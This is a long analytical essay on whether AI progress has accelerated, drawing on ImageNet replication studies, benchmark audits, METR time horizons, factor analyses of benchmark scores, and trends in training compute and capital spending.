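When a single test stays fixed, however, researchers can tune their systems to it for years, until the systems are good at those particular examples and little else. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test of 10,000 photographs. The photographs came from Flickr, like the originals, and from about the same years, and paid annotators checked the labels with nearly the same instructions. The researchers then ran dozens of existing networks on both the original test and the new one.

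Accuracy with one guess was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the second test set than on the first. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best network on the first set, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets, and PNASNet went from first to third.

The drop could have come from chance, from tuning to the old photographs, or from harder photographs in the new set. Chance would shift a score by about one point either way. Later networks lost slightly less than earlier ones, and each point gained on the old photographs went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Tuning should have had the opposite effect, since later networks came after more years of experiments on the same test. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to harder photographs, though they could not rule out tuning that had inflated every network's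 score equally.

Small changes in the choice of photographs had large effects on accuracy. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the share of annotators who agreed with the label. When they used only the photographs with the highest agreement, accuracy rose to about two points above the original level. They had tried to match agreement between the two sets, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching went wrong.

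Engstrom and colleagues explain the error with coins. If rigged coins that always land heads and fair coins are each flipped ten times, a few of the fair coins can also land heads every time. Those fair coins look rigged, but they probably won't repeat the result on the next ten flips. In the same way, some doubtful photographs in the large pool from Flickr looked clear because about ten annotators happened to accept them. When 40 new annotators judged each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this error, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

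This evidence makes the old record look trustworthy. Recht and colleagues modelled their test on ImageNet's validation photographs, which researchers used freely while developing their networks. Tuning a network to the contest's hidden photographs should have been harder.

The retest is also relevant to why ImageNet progress slowed. The table converts three of the accuracies into error rates, meaning the share of images a model gets wrong when allowed one guess. ResNet-152 is the 152-layer design from the team that won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

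| Network | Year | Error, old photographs | Error, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 43.5% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 21.7% | 33.0% |
| PNASNet | 2018 | 17.1% | 27.8% |

On the old photographs, errors fell by 50% in the first three years and by 21% in the next three. On the new ones, they fell by 41% and then 16%. The old test therefore somewhat overstates proportional progress in both periods, but progress slowed by about the same amount on both sets. In percentage points, the old test slightly understates the gains.

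If the slowdown had come mainly from a ceiling on the original test, it should have been weaker on photographs that the best network still gets wrong more than a quarter of the time. It was not, which makes a ceiling somewhat less likely as the main cause and a shortage of new ideas somewhat more likely. I would not conclude more than that, because the comparison rests on three networks, and photographs with doubtful labels or several objects can also limit a network's score when it has only one guess.

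### Tuning and faulty questions in recent benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that recent models had been tuned to benchmarks. They divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had published results and ten on which none had. If developers were training for the tests they advertise, their models should look stronger on the first group. They did, by 0.12 units of ability, or about two months of progress at the recent rate, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

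An effect of that size could not explain the speedup. Suppose the whole 0.12 units built up between April 2024 and the end of the data in November 2025. Removing it would lower the recent rate from 0.69 units a year to about 0.61, which is still 1.7 times the earlier rate.

Audits in 2026 found more serious problems in individual benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

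Leaked problems raise the scores of newer models and make progress look too fast, while faulty tests hold down the scores of strong models and make later progress look too slow. The audit implies that about 82 problems in a set of 500, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved 95% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 79%, and its successors would seem to stop improving at 84%. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's fit can allow for a ceiling below 100%. This removes part of the bias from faulty tests if the estimated ceiling is right, but nothing comparable corrects for leaks.

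FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents the corrected version, published in June after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Errors in the old set would have made strong models look weaker than they were, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

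QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the hardest tier appeared in July 2025, and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set in September 2026. Some of that rise comes from Epoch AI's corrections rather than from better models, but the corrections can explain only a little of it. If 42% of the problems in the original tier had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the sound problems.

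### Tasks longer than 16 hours

METR has too few long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Progress will seem to level off on a chart that treats such lower bounds as measurements. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours after a year, but the reported figure could still be "at least 16". When a horizon depends on only a few tasks, a couple of chance successes or failures can also change the estimate a lot.

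Adding longer tasks, as METR has since done, solves this problem but can create another, because the measured length of a task depends on who does it. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks from METR's code. If every timing were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but their growth rate would be unaffected. The measured rate is distorted only if the people timed on the new tasks are faster or slower than those timed on the old ones. Slower people would make the horizon seem to jump when models reach the new tasks, and faster people would hide real growth.

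### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the test set-up can matter. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps at hand as it works.

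Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Six weeks later, Astra raised the record by 32.5 points on its standard score, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, or by almost 70 points on its higher score. The contrast is greater on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 100%. On that scale, the gap between Astra's two scores is more than four times as large as the gain from Opus 5 to Astra's standard score.

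The higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do for customers who have those features. But we can't use it to measure the rate of progress unless we know what Claude Opus 5 would have scored with software that suited it equally well. Comparing an older model's standard score with a newer model's higher score makes progress look too fast, and going back to standard scores for the next model would make it look as if progress had stopped.

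## One method in many fields and one model on many tests

Each speedup of 2012–2016 took place in a single field, while the recent one appears in an index built from dozens of benchmarks. The early systems were narrow and the recent ones are broad, but one method, deep learning, produced the early speedups in different fields.

Deep learning spread quickly, and by 2016 researchers were using the same training recipe for photographs, speech, translation and Go. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short post made up mostly of charts, shows object detection, speech recognition and image recognition all improving after about 2012. But each field needed its own data and training, so a better image recogniser didn't improve speech recognition until somebody built a speech system on the same idea.

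A general model uses one set of weights for every task, so when its developer improves those weights, scores can rise in many fields on the same day. Deep learning was already a general method in 2012–2016, but general models came later.

### One image network for many image tasks

Researchers could reuse parts of the early networks, so these networks were not completely narrow. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, and removed its final steps, which assign a category. They kept the 4,096 numbers that a late layer produces for each photograph. For each new task, they trained only a simple classifier on those numbers and left OverFeat's weights unchanged.

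The table compares the results with those of the best rival that did not use a deep network. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for everyday objects, which are scored by mean average precision, a related measure. For the last column, the researchers also rescaled the numbers and added cropped and rotated copies of the training photographs.

| Task | Best rival | Reused network | Reused network, extra copies |
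|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain version lost to specialised systems on three of the four tasks, but the improved version beat them on all four. The specialised system for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its detectors. The one for birds used labels for the birds' body parts, and Razavian and colleagues didn't use those labels.

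Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) looked beyond that one network in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, asking whether networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on other images. They tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other sets of images, including food, cars, pets and textures. They measured the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy, which would be 1 if they rose together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they were unrelated.

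| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed network with a new classifier | 0.99 |
| Whole network retrained, starting from its ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| Same design trained from scratch | 0.55 |

Training from scratch tests the network's design separately from what it learned on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.55 overall, but it was 0.86 for the larger image sets and only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images.

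The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the versions that other developers had published, the correlation was low and could have been due to chance. Four common training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they changed accuracy on the other image sets by as much as choosing the worst network instead of the best. On two sets, the ImageNet weights hardly helped. One design identified car models with 93.3% accuracy starting from those weights and 92.7% starting from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

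Even with these limits, an advance on ImageNet was usually an advance in image recognition more generally. Despite this breadth, proportional gains on ImageNet still shrank in 2016 and 2017. Other image tasks that relied on ImageNet networks would have lost a source of improvement at the same time. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks but did not track progress from year to year, so we can't tell from their results whether progress on those tasks slowed too.

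Skill learned in one field did not carry over to others. AlphaGo's skill helped with nothing outside Go, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses it as the standard example of a superhuman system that could do only one thing.

### How text became a common format

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces general models to a specialised tool, the 2017 translation system called the Transformer. Researchers then noticed that they could rewrite many language tasks as questions with text answers. Training a network to continue text therefore also gives it practice at summarising, translating and judging whether a review is favourable. As developers trained larger networks on more of the internet, results on all these tasks improved together.

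This removed the step that had kept the early gains separate, since in 2015 a better network design helped each field only after new training in that field. Epoch AI recalls that by about 2020, models trained to predict the next piece of ordinary web text were beating specialised systems at task after task in language processing.

### One factor or several

Researchers have borrowed a technique from the study of human intelligence to find out how much the tests of general models have in common. Models take the place of people, and benchmarks take the place of exams. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number per model predicts most of the results.

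Principal component analysis looks for that number by finding the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis, a related technique, is designed to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each one, so percentages from the two techniques are not strictly comparable.

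Early results disagreed on whether a single factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation, but the statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as the researchers expected with only 29 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%.

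Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explains 79.4% of the variation among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Both studies used scores from the same public leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

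The choice of tests affects the answer. Epoch AI used a more varied collection, including tests of video understanding and of operating a computer, and found that the first component accounted for only about half the variation. The second component was of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that scored highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Zhu, by contrast, left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis, so the 79.4% applies to tests of text and code.

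The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and findings of three to studies that don't meet the technique's preconditions. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people. This is a fair objection to any claim about how many abilities a model has, but it is a weaker objection to the simpler finding that scores on existing benchmarks tend to rise together.

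Part of that finding comes from the passage of time. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Likewise, almost any two benchmarks look related in a sample that runs from old models to new ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor remained, and models of the same age still differed mainly in overall ability. Zhu's correction for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero.

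Model size may explain much of what is left. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that Kearns's correction for size lowered the average correlation in another collection of scores from 0.64 to 0.48. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If size and compute are the shared cause, breadth and investment are partly the same difference between the two periods and shouldn't be counted separately.

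Krakauer also found signs that the common factor has weakened. On four older benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after the first reasoning models. The last figure is based on four models, and Krakauer does not treat it as established. The share can also fall when models score near the maximum on old tests, because the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

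### What 40 benchmarks are worth

Correlated benchmarks carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose an analyst rescales $n$ benchmarks so that scores on each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of $r$. The variance of a model's average score is then

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With $m$ unrelated benchmarks, the variance of the average would be $1/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated benchmarks that would vary as much:

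$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The value of $m$ for 40 benchmarks with a correlation of $r = 0.8$ is $40/32.2$, or about 1.2. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly raises $m$, because it can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between each pair | Unrelated benchmarks equivalent to 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 40 |

These numbers are close to the real ones. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI calculates a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The correlation is 0.79 within a category, such as between two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 across categories. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, so they are also equivalent to about 1.2 independent benchmarks.

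The ECI is still a precise measure of what the benchmarks have in common. With a correlation of 0.8, about 20% of the variation on each benchmark is specific to that benchmark, and averaging 40 of them reduces this part to 0.5%. But faster gains on 40 correlated benchmarks are not 40 independent confirmations that AI has sped up. When many scores rise together, the most likely explanation is one cause that affects them all, so a forecaster counting past and present speedups should count the recent one once.

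A high correlation also does not mean that progress sped up on every benchmark. In this invented example, ability on test A rises steadily, while ability on test B starts rising twice as fast after the third model.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Test B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.99, although progress sped up on only one of them. Factor studies compare levels of ability, so they can show that the models have broad abilities, but not that the speedup is broad. To show that, researchers have to measure the rate of progress in each field. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures, but those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

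### Horizons and rates in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the widest comparison of rates. It estimates time horizons for several kinds of task from scores that others had published.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
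| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The second row shows that a field can be far behind the leading fields and still advance at the same rate. If its horizon is 50 times shorter and doubles every four months, it needs 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years, to reach their current level. That fits a cause that acts across many fields, some of which started later. But the gap was large in practice. On one test of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically took under two minutes, while the best AI systems of the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

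Driving improved much more slowly. A doubling time of 20 months means growth of about 50% a year, while a doubling time of four months means eightfold growth. But Tesla's software is trained for one job, so it is more comparable to AlphaGo than to GPT-5. Its slow progress is evidence that the general method still produces faster improvement in some fields than in others, but only weak evidence of how evenly a general model improves.

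METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its estimates are rough. Several benchmarks had only an overall score available, so the researchers assumed that success falls off with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. Some tests also lacked measured human times. For one mathematics contest, a researcher estimated how the three hours allowed would be divided among the 15 questions.

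The time-horizon method did not fit video at all, because longer videos are only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

The selection of fields is a more serious problem. METR says benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which again favours work that suits reinforcement learning. It lists management and nursing as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and both depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Physical work is missing too, apart from driving. Neither METR's main set of tasks nor Zhu's twelve benchmarks involve a robot, so they show breadth only across work that a person could do by typing.

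Even there, models do better when a computer can check the result. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when researchers judge work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR still expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's original study tried to account for this by rating each task's messiness from 0 to 16, based on features of real work such as unclear goals. It found fairly similar trends for its cleaner and messier tasks. But as Second Thoughts points out, the longer tasks averaged only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts expects that some kinds of work may improve more slowly, just as wind turbines became cheaper more slowly than transistors did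 as production grew.

The recent gains are therefore broader than AlexNet's or AlphaGo's, but the evidence for a broad speedup is strongest in fields where results can be checked automatically. For robots and for work that needs human judgement, we don't have comparable records from before and after 2024.

### What breadth does to settling

A general model's breadth weakens one of the three reasons for a benchmark curve to flatten, the ceiling on a single test. That ceiling matters much less when a model has thousands of other uses, and developers can keep improving the model after any one benchmark is saturated. The other two reasons still apply. A new training method can deliver its one-time gains in every field and then stop, and the growth of computing power can slow for every field at once.

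A shared cause changes the risk that many fields will stall at once. Suppose ten fields are improving, and each has a 20% chance of stalling next year. They might stall independently, or they might all depend on the same cause and stall together.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields that stall | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no field stalls | 11% | 80% |
| Chance that at least half stall | 3% | 20% |

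The average number of fields that stall in a year is the same whether their causes are separate or shared. With a shared cause, a year without any stall is much more likely, but so is a stall that affects most of AI. Such a broad stall would also come with less warning. When fields stall separately, a forecaster can take the first few slowdowns as a warning, whereas ten fields with one cause all look healthy until they stop together.

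The fields that deep learning changed in 2012–2016 were more separate than their common method suggests. Progress on ImageNet slowed in 2016, and language tests began to improve quickly soon afterwards. The speedups did not end together because each field still depended on its own data and new designs. Today's fields share a model as well as a method, so the different end dates of the earlier speedups are a poor guide to how the recent one would end.

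How much different benchmarks have in common is still in dispute. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor in benchmark scores, both of which would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

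If the deep explanation is right, research becomes more valuable as models become broader, because one discovery improves every use. A speedup could then last longer than in 2015, when engineers had to adapt each discovery field by field. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have to pay for each ability separately, so one who spreads a fixed budget over 20 abilities instead of 10 can spend only half as much on each.

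Some evidence favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability carried over freely. The lack of a speedup on WeirdML V2 also supports this explanation.

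None of this is decisive. Specialised training might still improve other abilities, and Epoch AI considers its own evidence from the Claude models weak. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in that data, so they can't be sure that a benchmark is unlike it.

Until someone settles that question, breadth is a poor reason to expect either continued acceleration or an early end. It removes one obstacle that may have slowed progress on ImageNet, but it also makes the recent speedup depend more on a single cause. If the contingent explanation is right, that cause is largely money, and general progress would continue only while developers could afford to keep improving every ability separately.

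## Investment and computing power then and now

AI developers have far more money and computing power than they had in 2012–2016. But the pace of progress depends mostly on how quickly computing power grows, and that growth is about as fast now as it was then, so the larger totals give little reason to expect faster progress.

### Hardware, training time and cost

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compares AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, with later image networks. To train AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues used 50 GPUs for about three weeks on the network that predicted expert moves, a day on improving it through play, and a week on the network that rated positions.

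Developers seldom publish such details for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the rate Epoch AI assumes for another model, a single H100 would need about 19 million days to complete the run.

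| System | Year | Hardware and time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GPUs, 5 to 6 days | 11 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 50 GPUs, about 29 days | 1,450 |
| ResNeXt-101 (images) | 2017 | 8 GPUs, over 10 days | over 80 |
| NoisyStudent (images) | 2019 | about 1,000 Google AI chips, 6 days | 6,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | estimated from total operations | 19 million |

The chips also became much faster, so the table understates the growth.

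The cost of a recent model is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the computing cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took $3\times10^{24}$ operations, at about $6 million. At the same price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion. Its actual cost could be much higher or lower, and neither figure includes the experiments that came before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year.

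### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Most of the money goes into capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 plans of four large technology companies.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
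| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has published plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

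Analysts disagree about the total. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* reports that JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects a 50% rise to $1.2 trillion for the largest cloud companies, and the research firm Entext expects growth of about 25%. These forecasts cover different groups of companies, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the growth rates also differ widely.

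Much of this spending has little to do with training the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most resources had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10% to 15%, and it used part of that to answer customers' questions. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

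### Why the level of spending does not set the pace

In the simple model that fits Constantin's account of deep learning, performance is $P=a+k\ln C$, where $C$ is computing power. If $C$ grows by a factor of $G$ every year, then

$$P_{t+1}-P_t=k\ln(G\,C_t)-k\ln C_t=k\ln G$$

Progress speeds up only if computing power grows faster, whatever its starting level. Suppose two developers both multiply their computing power by five every year, but one has a thousand times as much as the other. The developer with more stays 4.3 years ahead, because $\ln 1000/\ln 5=4.3$, but both improve at the same rate. Similarly, a developer who suddenly gets ten times as much computing power makes a one-time jump equal to 1.4 years of progress.

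A constant growth factor therefore gives a straight line, and a smaller factor gives a flatter one. If computing power goes from growing fivefold a year to doubling, its annual contribution to progress falls from $1.61k$ to $0.69k$, or by a factor of 2.3.

Total progress would slow by 43% if better algorithms kept arriving at the pace Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, regardless of growth in computing power. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this in their model and conclude that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in computing power. All progress would then slow by the full factor of 2.3. If the ECI behaved the same way, it would rise by 6 points a year instead of 14.

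According to one estimate based on OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The estimate assumes that the time horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is a weak point because growth in the time horizon seems to have sped up in 2024.

The ECI's rate of increase nearly doubled in 2024. By the same arithmetic, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about twentyfold a year to cause this speedup on its own. But Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. So something else changed, most likely how developers divided computing power among the stages of training.

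### How fast training compute grew

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues later studied 123 milestone systems. According to Discover, they found that training compute had doubled every 17 to 29 months before 2010 and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and it attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

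| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1959–2010 | 17–29 months | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 4–9 months | 2.5- to 8-fold |
| Epoch AI, all models | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

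OpenAI's estimate is probably too high as a guide to the whole field. It runs from a network that a university group trained on two GPUs to systems from large companies. Sevilla and colleagues treat those large systems, which began to appear around 2015, as a separate trend that bigger corporate budgets made possible. The estimate therefore includes a one-time jump in budgets as well as steady growth.

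On any of these estimates, training compute grew at least several times faster after about 2010 than before, and it has kept up roughly that pace. Growth in compute therefore sped up in the earlier period, while the recent period has more compute but no clear increase in its growth rate. Investment clearly differs between the two periods, but this gives little reason to expect a different rate of progress.

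### A warning from 2020

Thompson and colleagues thought that such growth could not last. They gathered 1,058 research papers and compared the performance of image, language and translation systems with the computing power behind them. For ImageNet they found

$$\text{error}\propto C^{-0.11}$$

This has the same form as the logarithmic model, with $-\ln(\text{error})$ as the measure of performance and $k=0.11$. Halving the error takes about 500 times as much computing power, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 15,000 times.

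If computing power grows tenfold a year, a rounded version of OpenAI's figure, the formula predicts that errors fall by 22% a year. That is close to the rate at which ImageNet's winners reduced errors in 2016 and 2017, but only a little over half their rate from 2012 to 2015. Growth in computing power may explain the later rate, and new designs the extra gains before that. But the close match is partly luck, because most of the largest training runs were not for ImageNet and the contest allowed five guesses per photograph.

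Thompson and colleagues estimated, in the more optimistic of their two projections, that reducing the error rate to 5% with a single guess would take 100,000 times as much computing power as the systems of 2020 used. They concluded that progress along existing lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", and expected researchers to need much more efficient methods, either within deep learning or outside it.

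Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of leading language models has since risen about 10,000-fold. The cost of a training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, or roughly a thousandfold in total. Companies paid for this because general models attracted hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, which a slightly better score on ImageNet could not have done.

Thompson and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about how much anyone would pay, but their basic calculation still holds. Each gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last, so growth at this rate has to end at some level of spending. In 2020 the cost of a training run had room to grow a thousandfold, but a second thousandfold increase, from about $1 billion, would bring it to $1 trillion.

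### Reinforcement learning's low base

The two periods are most alike in that researchers in each found a new use for computing power that had barely been tried at scale. Neural networks were decades old in 2012, but according to Thompson and colleagues, moving them to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Researchers could then train much larger networks, and they could keep expanding cheaply for years.

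In 2024 the new use of computing power was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI attributes o1's large improvement over GPT-4o to this method rather than to much more training compute. The first such training runs were small. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1, took $6\times10^{23}$ operations and cost about $1 million. That was a fifth of the compute used to train its base model and less than a hundredth of that used in the largest training runs of the time. For one Nvidia model with similar scores, reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model.

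Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power to train o3 as it used for o1, and the two models came out four months apart. The tenfold figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage of training.

Growth like that can't continue for long, because reinforcement learning soon needs the whole training budget. Suppose it starts at 1% of a budget that grows fivefold a year, while its own computing power grows tenfold every five months, or about 250-fold a year. It reaches the whole budget after $t$ years, where

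$$0.01\times10^{12t/5}=5^{t},\qquad t=\frac{\ln 100}{2.4\ln 10-\ln 5}\approx1.18$$

That is about 14 months.

| Month | Reinforcement learning | Total budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.8 | 26% |
| 14 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 100% |

After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget, which doubles about every five months. In the logarithmic model, its contribution to progress falls by a factor of 3.4. In practice, the slowdown would start earlier, because developers also need computing power to train the base model.

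The starting share doesn't change the date much. Catching up takes 21 months from a share of 0.1% and seven months from 10%. If the catch-up began with o1 in September 2024, it ends in November 2025 with a starting share of 1%, or in June 2026 with 0.1%.

### Forecasts that the boost would end

In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that if the computing power used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and progress in reasoning models might then slow. Developers could also run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips. But progress could stay fast after the growth in computing power slowed if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains.

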